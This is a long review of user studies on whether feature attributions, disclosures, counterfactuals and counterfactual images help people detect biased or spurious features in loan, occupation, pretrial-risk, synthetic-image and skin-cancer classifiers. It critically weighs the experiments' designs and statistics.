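The ratio here is 0.54 / 0.70, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and US guidelines on employee selection treat anything below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio does not account for who would have repaid. If two groups repay at different rates, a lender can reach parity by approving unqualified people from the group with the lower approval rate, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* points out. Here the women and the men have the same finances, so a difference in repayment cannot justify the gap.

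Adding a gender field to the 200 records and switching every entry would not change any prediction. A more thorough test would also change whatever depends on gender. A male version of the applicant would not have gone to a women's college, so the reviewer would have to decide which college he would have gone to instead.

A counterfactual on the proxy does show something for the 16 women with middling finances and a degree from a women's college, because changing the college turns their refusals into approvals. A program might report that the model would have approved one of them if she had gone to Kenyon instead of Bryn Mawr. To recognise a possible fault, the reader must know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and consider whether there is an innocent reason to prefer Kenyon graduates, such as higher earnings. A reader who knows neither college learns only that the model scores one higher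 than the other. The other 24 graduates of women's colleges have no such counterfactual, because the model approves 12 of them anyway and would refuse the other 12 whatever college they had attended.

### Loan profiles with a planted bias

Goyal and colleagues created this situation with data from Prosper, a website for small loans. About 14,000 of the loans had a known outcome. The data did not include gender, which US law forbids lenders to consider, so the researchers assigned each borrower a fictional gender such that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then generated a college to go with each borrower's gender, using only liberal arts colleges of similar rank so that the women's colleges would not seem worse. They trained some models with gender as an input and others with college instead. Both kinds learned to count the added feature against women.

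The 350 participants were American crowdworkers, and each worked with one kind of model. They judged ten loan applicants, five women and five men, one at a time. Each profile listed five real features, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's occupation, plus either gender or college. Participants also saw the model's prediction, and 206 of them saw a feature attribution with a bar for each feature. They gave their own forecast on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Afterwards they rated how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders, and could mark unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI.

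That survey was the first mention of fairness, so participants had judged the first ten applicants without being prompted to consider it. All participants then read about the 80% rule and learned that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. About half of those with the college model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code as a proxy for race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants and answered the survey again.

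Before the disclosure, people with the college model could compare its decisions for women and men only if they recognised the women's colleges, because they never saw an applicant's gender. Even people with the gender model could hardly have found the bias by counting approvals, since the men it approved outnumbered the women by only one.

### Noticing the bias and following it

The table below gives the average effects. A negative change in rating means participants thought the model was less fair. The survey's statements about trust used a scale from 1 to 5. The parity columns describe the participants' own decisions, and an asterisk marks changes that Goyal and colleagues count as statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

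| | Gender model: rating | Gender model: parity | College model: rating | College model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding attributions, before any disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing bias, without attributions | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing bias and correlations, without attributions | n/a | n/a | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing bias, with attributions | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
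| Disclosing bias and correlations, with attributions | n/a | n/a | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Attributions and full disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Attributions helped people notice the direct bias but not the proxy. People who saw an attribution bar for gender rated the model 0.89 points less fair than people who saw only its predictions. A bar for college made no significant difference. The experiment included no unbiased model, so it cannot measure how often attributions raise false alarms, but the college result is some evidence that they do not make people suspicious of every model. The experiment did not test whether people would object as strongly to a model that gave gender a tiny, harmless weight.

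In both cases, attributions also made participants' own decisions less equal. With the gender model, they lowered the share of women whom participants approved by 13 percentage points, or about two fewer approvals of women for every three participants. With the college model, the drop was seven points. Approval of men did not change significantly in either case. On average, then, people with the gender model became more aware of its bias and also followed it more closely.

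Goyal and colleagues suggest that an attribution helps people rationalise a prediction, and the participants' written comments about colleges support this. Without attributions, participants relied on their own impressions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With attributions, participants mistook the model's bias for a difference in college quality. Some explained that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and others described mixed colleges as good ones.

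For the gender model, part of the fall in parity may reflect hesitation rather than agreement with the model, because the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement. Participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended either to predict that she would repay or to answer neutral. Someone who saw the bar for gender, stopped trusting the prediction and chose the middle of the scale would count as having refused her. An analysis that excluded neutral answers would help to separate hesitation from agreement.

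Attributions also raised participants' accuracy, by about four points with the gender model and two with the college model, but these gains are weak evidence in favor of attributions. The researchers had added an invented feature, so they could not use the original outcomes directly. They instead estimated each applicant's chance of repaying, partly from the link they had planted between gender and repayment. By this measure, a participant who marked women down would tend to become more accurate. A lender that checked its staff's decisions against records shaped by past discrimination could see the same misleading improvement.

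### What disclosure added

Disclosure had the largest effect on people who worked with the college model and could see its attributions. When they learned of both the bias and the correlations, their fairness ratings fell by 0.66 and the parity of their decisions rose by 0.16. Without attributions, the same disclosure lowered the ratings but did not significantly change the decisions. Goyal and colleagues think that participants without attributions knew the model was biased but could not tell which predictions to overturn. This is plausible because the attribution bar for college shows how much a women's college counted against a particular applicant.

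The improvement mostly reversed harm that the attributions had done. The last row of the table shows that people given both attributions and full disclosure were much more likely to call the model unfair than people given neither, but their decisions were hardly more equal. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice a proxy, but not for making decisions fairer.

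The before-and-after comparisons also lack a control group that went straight on to the next ten cases. Between the two sets of applicants, every participant answered a question about fairness between genders and received some disclosure, so some of the change could come from practice or from the hint in the question.

Comparing the two kinds of disclosure avoids this problem, because both groups had the same practice and the same hint. Among people who saw attributions, the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the college model rose by 22 percentage points after full disclosure (the bias and the correlations), but by three after disclosure of the bias alone. Knowing which colleges are women's colleges clearly helped people recognise the unfairness. The evidence that it improved their decisions is weaker. Parity rose by 0.16 after full disclosure and by 0.10 after disclosure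 of the bias alone, each with a standard error of 0.035, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even full information did not persuade everyone. Some participants forgot which colleges were mixed. Others recognised the bias but still answered neutral or agreed with the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Before any disclosure, people who trusted AI more in general were also more likely to consider the college model, which was biased through a proxy, fair. General trust had no significant effect on ratings of the gender model.

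Disclosure also requires that somebody has measured the bias. To calculate parity and each college's correlation with gender, a lender needs to know the gender of at least a sample of applicants, so a lender that never records gender can't calculate them. A lender that does have the figures should first repair the model, not ask loan officers to compensate for it. Goyal and colleagues reply that repair is not always possible, for instance when a firm can only send inputs to somebody else's model and read the outputs.

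*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports a more encouraging result for disclosing bias while people are deciding. Forty-eight people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when deciding alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with the display added.

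But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the display, and such gaps shrink with more decisions. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. If people had been right 60% of the time regardless of race, and each decision had been independent, the expected gaps would have been about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. Even so, chance would produce about the same decline as the one observed, so the decline is not good evidence that the display made anyone fairer.

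### More overrides, but not better ones

People who distrust a biased model may reject more of its recommendations without rejecting the mistaken ones. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It classed three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors, and was right about the other eight people.

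The researchers trained two models that gave the same 14 recommendations but used entirely different words. One relied on words that predict gender, including pronouns, words such as "husband" and "wife", and proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". The other relied on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Participants either saw one model's most influential words highlighted by the attribution method LIME or saw no highlights. Since the recommendations were identical, any difference between the groups had to come from the highlights.

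People who saw gendered words highlighted considered the AI less fair and overrode it more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The difference in override rates was 4.5 percentage points, according to Gallaga's news article on the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?* That is less than one extra override per person over 14 biographies. Their overrides were no more likely to correct the AI's mistakes, and neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate than no highlighting.

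Still, the gendered highlights narrowed the gap between the error rates for women and men. That looks like fairer decision-making, but the gap can narrow even if people can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The AI was wrong about three of the four women who were professors and none of the three men who were, a gap of 75 percentage points. If people overrode one recommendation in five at random, they would correct some of the errors about these women and add some about the men. On average, they would be wrong about 65% of the women and 20% of the men, so the gap would fall to 45 points, while their accuracy over all 14 biographies would fall from 57% to 54%.

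The job-related highlights had the opposite effect, which is more worrying for a reviewer. People who saw them followed the stereotyped recommendations more often, for instance by classing more male teachers as professors, and the gap in error rates widened. The AI's recommendations were just as skewed in the other group. A proxy that looks relevant to the task could reassure people in the same way.

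Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that attributions encourage people to judge a model by whether it uses information about gender. They consider this a poor rule because a model can make unequal errors without using it. Their experiment does not show how people respond to proxies specifically, because the gendered words included obvious ones like pronouns.

Explanations may also keep affecting decisions after people stop seeing them. Goyal and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bidding in rental housing markets, varying how biased the AI was and whether participants saw explanations. Explanations made people's decisions less fair, and this continued after they removed both the predictions and the explanations. Kuhl and Bush found a lasting effect in the opposite direction with their false counterfactuals, but the result is too uncertain to show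 that counterfactuals are safer.

### Counterfactuals in front of judges

The evidence on proxies so far is mainly about attributions. Goyal and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues tested only attributions, and the summary of the housing experiment does not include the type of explanation. None of these experiments is known to have shown people counterfactuals or similar past cases from a model with a proxy bias. A counterfactual might work better than an attribution bar because it shows directly that a different college would have changed the decision. But participants who inferred from a bar that a women's college was bad could conclude the same from a counterfactual.

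In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues studied how professionals use counterfactuals, but did not plant a fault for them to find. They interviewed eight sitting US state court judges with an average of 16 years on the bench. All of them worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age, prior convictions and failures to appear in court, to score the risk of a new arrest and of missing a hearing. A table then converts the scores into a recommendation, from unconditional release to detention.

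Race is not among the nine facts, but some of them may act as proxies for it. Yacoby and colleagues note that felony convictions fall disproportionately on non-white defendants. They hoped that if a judge learned that a conviction had changed the recommendation, she would ask what the crime was, and perhaps lower her estimate of the risk if it had not been violent.

The judges thought aloud as they decided the cases of invented defendants based on real ones from Iowa. They first saw the facts and the recommendation and made a decision. Then they saw counterfactuals and could change it. To produce these, a program had tried every combination of the nine facts and kept those that differed from the defendant's in one respect and changed the recommendation. For example, a judge might read that one fewer conviction would have led to a milder recommendation, and one more missed hearing to a stricter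 one.

At first the judges took these changes for new facts about the defendant. They wanted to know what the extra pending charge was, and were puzzled that the same man could deserve both milder and stricter treatment. A judge who made this mistake in court could detain someone over a conviction that did not exist. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored the changes. The question in the paper's title was one judge's reason for ignoring them.

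After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of the next four judges could then explain counterfactuals correctly, but they ignored them too. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but they do not ask what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The judges' reactions were strikingly consistent, but eight judges, who averaged 4.4 cases each, are too few to support a general claim about the profession, and a different display might have worked better.

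Some judges used their experience and the ordinary report, not the counterfactuals, to identify what they saw as problems with the system. One considered it invalid for domestic violence cases. Another objected that a young man with no criminal history had not received the lowest score for new criminal activity, a score the researchers attribute to his age. In the comments quoted in the paper, no judge suggests that prior convictions could be a proxy for race. The researchers had not asked the judges to look for bias, so this does not show that they would have missed it if asked.

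The judges' reason for ignoring counterfactuals is also less persuasive for someone deciding whether to approve a model. A judge must decide about the defendant in front of her, and a conviction he doesn't have is no reason to detain him. A reviewer wants to know how the model would treat other people, so she needs the hypothetical case. One judge came close to this view, saying that if a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and prompt questions to whoever had built the system.

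Yacoby and colleagues suggest that people might find counterfactuals more useful if they could ask the model their own what-if questions instead of reading a list. A reviewer of the college model could then try each college in turn while keeping the rest of an application fixed. If the applicant were near the cutoff, the model would tend to refuse the application with a women's college and approve it with a mixed one. To recognize this pattern, the reviewer would still have to know which ones are women's colleges.

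## Finding a spurious feature with counterfactual images

A reviewer of the college model could change one entry on an application and run the model again. She cannot do this with an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, because an image file stores only pixels, with no separate entry for the hospital tag or the lighting. Instead, a program can create a counterfactual image by redrawing the picture so that the model's prediction changes. The reviewer then compares the two versions. If the only visible change is that the tag has disappeared, she has probably found a spurious signal.

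### How to redraw a picture

A useful counterfactual image has to change something that people can notice, and ideally only one such thing at a time. The obvious method, searching for the smallest change to the pixels that flips the prediction, tends to produce an adversarial example instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the change in such an example is often barely visible and can resemble random noise.

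Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, solved this with an invertible neural network. An ordinary image classifier discards information as it computes, so many different pictures can end up with the same internal features, and nobody can work back from the features to the picture. An invertible network keeps everything. It turns an image x into a list of features z, and running it in reverse turns z back into x:

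z = φ(x) and x = φ⁻¹(z)

To classify the image, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the logit, which is another name for the log-odds:

f(x) = wᵀz + b

To make a counterfactual, a program adds a multiple α of the weights w to the features and inverts the result:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The logit of the new image is

wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α wᵀw

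so it has changed by exactly α wᵀw, and the program can choose α to reach any prediction it needs. Suppose there are only two features, with z = (2, −3), w = (1, 2) and b = 1. The logit is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3. To raise it to +3, the program needs a change of 6. Since wᵀw = 5, it sets α to 1.2, which moves the features to (3.2, −0.6). It then runs the network backwards to see what an image with those features looks like. No shorter step through feature space would change the logit by as much. Sixt and colleagues also trained the network to produce realistic images when it runs in reverse.

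The method works only if the classifier is invertible. This is a large drawback, because a lender or hospital that buys a finished model of another kind can't use the method.

### When a second network does the drawing

When a classifier is already trained, researchers usually leave it unchanged and train a separate network, the generator, to redraw its inputs. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes this approach for classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a similar technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, to audit five skin-cancer classifiers.

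In this technique, the generator must produce an image that looks real and gets the requested prediction from the classifier. It must also be able to turn that image back into something close to the original. To make the images realistic, another network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

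None of these requirements ensures that every change affects the classifier's output. In the original version of the technique, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. Suppose that photographs of malignant moles often include a ruler, but the classifier doesn't use rulers. A generated "malignant" image will then pass more easily as real if it has a ruler, so the generator learns to add one. A reviewer who sees the ruler appear will wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of every kind, so adding a ruler no longer makes a "malignant" image more likely to pass as real.

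It can be hard to tell whether a strange change in a counterfactual image comes from the generator or the classifier. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a competing method that put dark patches on some women's chins when making faces look older to an age classifier. The paper attributes the patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data, and treats them as an error in the explanation. But a classifier trained on those faces might itself have learned to associate dark chins with older age, in which case the patches would show a reviewer a spurious feature that the classifier uses.

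Counterfactual images can also fail to reveal a classifier's reliance on a feature because the generator doesn't reproduce that feature. DeGrave and colleagues replaced the original generator partly because it lost fine details such as hair, and hair turned out to influence some of the classifiers. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) list missing objects, visual artefacts and inherited biases among the weaknesses of image generators.

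Some generated images don't change the prediction. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) built a generator for a classifier of shoes, and 87.7% of its counterfactuals got the opposite prediction. Running the classifier on the new image easily catches the failures. But if the image differs from the original in three visible ways, this check shows only that the three changes together flip the prediction, not which of them caused the flip. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still calls generating valid visual counterfactuals a challenging problem.

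### Peekies and Stretchies

To test whether counterfactual images help people, Sixt and colleagues needed a model whose faults they knew. They wrote a program called Two4Two that draws two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs set towards the middle of its body, while a Stretchy has that pair set outwards. On a scale of leg position from 0 to 1, Peekies range from 0 to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 to 1. In the narrow overlap, leg position alone doesn't identify the animal, so a model can gain accuracy there by using another feature.

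The researchers planted two biases, one in the animals' colour and one in block shape. In the overlap, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, but this link fades as the legs become easier to read. Where the legs are clear, Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly rounded ones, but in the overlap block shape is random, so it adds no information beyond the legs. Background colour and the animal's posture (how it bends and turns) are unrelated to class.

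A model may not use every correlation in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues measured how much their network relied on each attribute. The network classified 96.7% of test images correctly. They could redraw any animal with one attribute changed and the rest fixed, which is the image equivalent of the flip test for tabular data.

| Attribute changed | Linked to the class? | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
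|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | By definition | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | Where the legs are ambiguous | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape | Where the legs are clear | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | No | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Turning left or right | No | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | No | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. A high value means that changing the attribute in one direction reliably pushes the prediction in one direction. In the table, bending flips almost as many predictions as shape does and moves the logit slightly more. But bending pushes some animals towards Peeky and others towards Stretchy with no pattern, whereas rounder blocks tend to push towards Stretchy. Sixt and colleagues count legs, colour and shape as relevant to the model, and background and posture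 as irrelevant. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong by this standard, but the mistake is understandable because bending does change predictions.

The participants were crowdworkers with academic degrees. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the type of explanation they would see, and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the system, with the explanation in front of them, and earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. Guessing would get half right. Two of the five attributes were irrelevant, so the task measured false alarms as well as hits, which many of the fairness experiments did not. The task was easier than a real review in one respect, because participants chose from a list and did not have to think of colour themselves.

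Sixt and colleagues considered asking users whether the model was fit for deployment, but decided against it because users in their pilot studies said yes even when they knew the model was biased. They give no figures for this.

### What people found

One group in the experiment saw a grid of 50 images in five columns, which Sixt and colleagues regard as the baseline that other explanations should outperform. The columns are ordered by the model's predictions, from Peeky with very high certainty to Stretchy with very high certainty, with a middle column marked "unsure". The grid shows only real inputs and the model's predictions for them.

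A first study with 50 people tested whether the grid left any room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that leg position was relevant and 74% recognised that shape was. Only 49% recognised the role of colour, which was no better than guessing.

The main study assigned 240 people to see the grid, counterfactuals or automatically discovered concepts. Each row of the counterfactual display showed one animal that the invertible network had redrawn five times, so that the network's prediction moved from Peeky to Stretchy. A program found the concepts by splitting the activity in a middle layer of the network into ten components and keeping the five that correlated best with the logit. Participants saw example images for each concept with the matching regions highlighted. All three displays contained the same number of images. The table gives the percentage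 of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept.

| | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals (62 people) | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Plain grid (71 people) | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Concepts (59 people) | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise the role of the legs (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.033), but made them worse at judging the background (p = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-attribute comparisons, though they corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

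The gain on colour matters most to a reviewer, because colour was the planted bias that the model used most and that people with the grid usually found hardest. The extra false alarms that came with it do not seem to reflect general suspicion, since the two groups did almost equally well on posture, the other irrelevant attribute. The trouble with the background arose because its colour changed very slightly along each row of counterfactuals. Twenty-nine participants saw no change and rightly called the background irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background mattered.

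Sixt and colleagues measured these changes with another network, which they had trained to predict the attributes from an image. On average, leg position varied by 0.66 along a row, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. So even an exact inverse guarantees only that the redrawn image gets the intended logit, not that everything visible in the image helped to produce it.

The overall comparison also depends on which participants were excluded. Two annotators read the written answers and removed people who had seriously misunderstood the task or had copied and pasted their answers. This removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only nine of the 80 who saw the grid. If everyone removed had guessed, both full groups would have averaged about 77%, eliminating the small advantage of counterfactuals. On colour, counterfactuals would still have been ahead, 75% to 58%.

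Participants who saw concepts did far worse than guessing, so the display must have misled them rather than just failed to inform them. Four in five thought the background was relevant. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, and participants who expected only the legs to be highlighted concluded that the legs did not matter. Colour and shape also occupy the same region, so highlighting can't separate them. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Heat maps have the same limitation, though this experiment did not include them. The result is stronger evidence against this display than against concepts in general, because the concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34).

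### Why a plain grid is hard to beat

The grid shows existing images, so it can't contain drawing errors. It also makes irrelevant features easy to spot. If red and blue backgrounds appear in every column, the background probably doesn't matter, and 96% of the people who used the grid got this right. Looking at examples can also reveal bias in real systems. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping program, which favoured white people over people of colour. Ordinary users discovered this by looking at how it cropped their pictures.

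People can still misread a grid. Whichever display they saw, many participants expected every image to fit the rule. They concluded that colour was irrelevant because both Stretchies and Peekies could be blue, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. Brief instructions might therefore help people using the grid as much as a new kind of explanation would, though the experiment did not test this.

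A more serious weakness is that the grid shows what correlates with a prediction, not what causes it. Most Peekies with clearly visible legs have cubic blocks. A model that used only the legs would therefore put mostly cubes at one end of the grid and mostly rounded blocks at the other, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that it used shape. In this experiment the model did use shape, so the 93% of people who said so were correct, but they could not have told from the grid if it had not. The experiment had no attribute that correlated with the class but that the model ignored. With such an attribute, counterfactuals might have done much better than the grid, because a well-made counterfactual should leave that attribute unchanged.

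This situation is common outside the laboratory. X-rays from two hospitals may differ in the tag, the brightness and the patient's position, and a model may use only one of these. A grid would make all three look equally suspect.

Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new explanation with the grid costs about £1,400. That is small compared with the cost of developing a method, so developers who claim that a new explanation reveals bias have little excuse for not making the comparison.

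### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues applied counterfactual images to five classifiers: two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), an academic model called ModelDerm, a reproduction of another well-known academic model (DeepDerm), and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. All five did poorly on a set of photographs that none had been trained on, but this result did not show why.

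For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first discarded images with obvious drawing errors. They then compared the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier it came from. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later with the help of a list compiled from their earlier answers. The analysis used 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 taken with ordinary cameras.

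The dermatologists most often noted a difference in how dark the lesion was. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more malignant, which agrees with medical practice. The pinkness, texture, hair and brown spots of the background skin also differed between the benign and malignant versions for one or more classifiers, and Scanoma and ModelDerm treated prominent skin grooves as a sign of a benign lesion. In *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave explains that pinkness could come from the photograph's lighting or colour balance.

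The researchers could test this suspicion directly because a program can change a photograph's tint and leave everything else alone. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and reran the classifiers. As the dermatologists' notes implied, pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it confirms, without using a generator, a fault that people had found in generated images.

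The same check shows that how often dermatologists note a difference is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition model, in 42% of its pairs. But when the researchers altered the tint, DeepDerm's output changed the most, dropping by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the frequency also depends on how easily people notice an attribute and on what the generator tends to produce.

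In the ordinary photographs, the malignant versions often had darker background skin, most noticeably for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. This raises a fairness concern, because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer would be relying on something close to a protected attribute. However, the generator may mix up skin tone with shadow and exposure, so the images can't show which of these the classifier responds to. DeGrave and colleagues argue that relying on shadow or exposure would also be a concern, because camera settings often suit light skin better. The tint experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it changed the hue of the images and not their brightness.

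Only the dermatologists' observation about tint was independently checked. Nobody had planted a fault in these classifiers, so the study could not measure how many faults the two dermatologists missed or how many of their notes were false alarms. It also had no group that looked at a plain grid of benign and malignant predictions. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such a grid would not show which differences affect the classifier's predictions. That is correct in principle, but dermatologists might still have noticed the pink photographs in a grid, and the tint experiment would then have confirmed the fault just as well.

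The method is practical for a manufacturer or a regulator, but not for a single clinic. Each dermatologist took about half an hour to annotate 20 pairs, so 100 pairs for one classifier would take each about two and a half hours. Training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics card, and each classifier needed a separate generator for each type of photograph.

### What stays the same

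A reviewer also wants to know what a model ignores, and a feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't tell her that. Mertes and colleagues tried to supply this information with what they call alterfactual explanations. The program changes the image as much as it can without changing the prediction or the distance to the decision boundary. For an original image x, it looks for an image a that

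maximises d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

where d is distance, M is the model's prediction and B is the decision boundary. An ankle boot might come back with a different colour and a wider shaft but the same prediction.

Mertes and colleagues tested counterfactual and alterfactual explanations on 131 people aged 18 to 29, using a model that tells ankle boots from sneakers. Participants saw no explanation, counterfactuals, alterfactuals, or both types, and predicted the model's decision for eight shoes. The model had misclassified half of the shoes. Participants who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, predicted significantly better than those who saw no explanation. The researchers report no such gain for counterfactuals alone.

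Participants also rated whether four features mattered to the model, which is closer to the task that Sixt and colleagues set. None of the explanations made a significant difference (p = 0.46). People without any explanation did very well at identifying the relevant features, a boot shaft and a raised heel, presumably because anyone would use these to tell a boot from a sneaker. Common sense was a good guide because the model had no planted fault, but it doesn't help people find a spurious signal, which has no sensible connection to what the model is classifying. The correct answers were also uncertain. The researchers had chosen the features based on their own experience with the model and on LIME and SHAP, and they concede that this may not describe the model accurately.

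*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tested counterfactual images on people without medical training. Sixt and colleagues say that participants in that test, too, had to predict a model's output. This is a demanding test of understanding, but someone can predict a model's output well without knowing that the model has a fault, if the fault rarely affects the output.

Some models are faulty because they ignore something they should use. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generated counterfactual frames of the video game Space Invaders for a program that could not detect its own laser cannon. Each frame showed a situation in which the program would have made the opposite move, but the cannon never moved, whereas it sometimes did in frames generated for a normal program. To find this fault, a viewer has to notice across many frames that one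 object stays still, which is harder than noticing a change. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, designed a suitable test, in which non-experts had to say which of two game-playing programs was flawed. One group used generated frames, and the other used the most similar frames from the game itself. Unlike the dermatology audit, this design includes a sound program and a rival explanation.

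### Convincing pictures

In many papers on counterfactual images, people only judge the pictures. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), participants tried to pick out the edited face in each of ten pairs. The 66 responses averaged 5.15 correct, about the 5 expected by chance. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), ophthalmology experts could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones.

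These are real achievements in image generation, but they are not evidence that anyone can find a fault. Realism may even make a reviewer's task harder. If the generator leaves a smudge, she has a reason to distrust the image, but she has no such clue when a realistic image shows a change that has nothing to do with the classifier.

*DEXTER* (2025) reports a study somewhat closer to the reviewer's task. *DEXTER* generates pictures of what a classifier responds to, for example when it recognises a dog sled, and 100 people judged how well these pictures matched the parts of real images that the classifier attended to. This match matters more than whether the pictures look real, but participants did not have to decide whether the classifier was relying on the wrong thing. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) aims to repair models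 automatically. It lets people accept or reject pairs of original and counterfactual images, but in most of the experiments another network did this.

Baia and Cavallaro's method explains why a classifier considers a photograph too private to share, without generating a new image. A program writes a description of the photograph, picks out words such as "woman" or "license", and subtracts the numerical representation of those words from that of the image. If the prediction changes from private to public, the method gives those words as the explanation. By sorting the explanations into topics, the researchers found that private images in one dataset were mostly sexual, whereas those in another included cars, documents and smartphones. This is a useful discovery about the data, but they did not test whether other people could make it too.

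They did run a check that every paper of this kind should include. They added random noise to the image's representation instead of subtracting words, up to 200 times per image. At least one of these random changes flipped the prediction for 22% of the images in one dataset and 46% in the other. When they required at least 0.7 confidence in the new prediction, the figures fell to 3% and 26%. So a flip by itself proves little, and an explanation in plain words can look just as sensible when random noise would also have flipped the prediction.

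A reviewer who suspects a particular feature can also make the counterfactual by hand and, unlike the user of a generator, know exactly what has changed. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), crowdworkers helped identify patterns that a model wrongly associated with a class. The researchers then found pictures of such a pattern with a search engine, pasted them into photographs of other things, and checked whether the model now predicted the associated class. The edited images do not look realistic, and a model may react to the pasted edges as well as to the pattern. A reviewer can check for this by pasting in an unrelated image of the same size.

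## Tracing a fault to training examples

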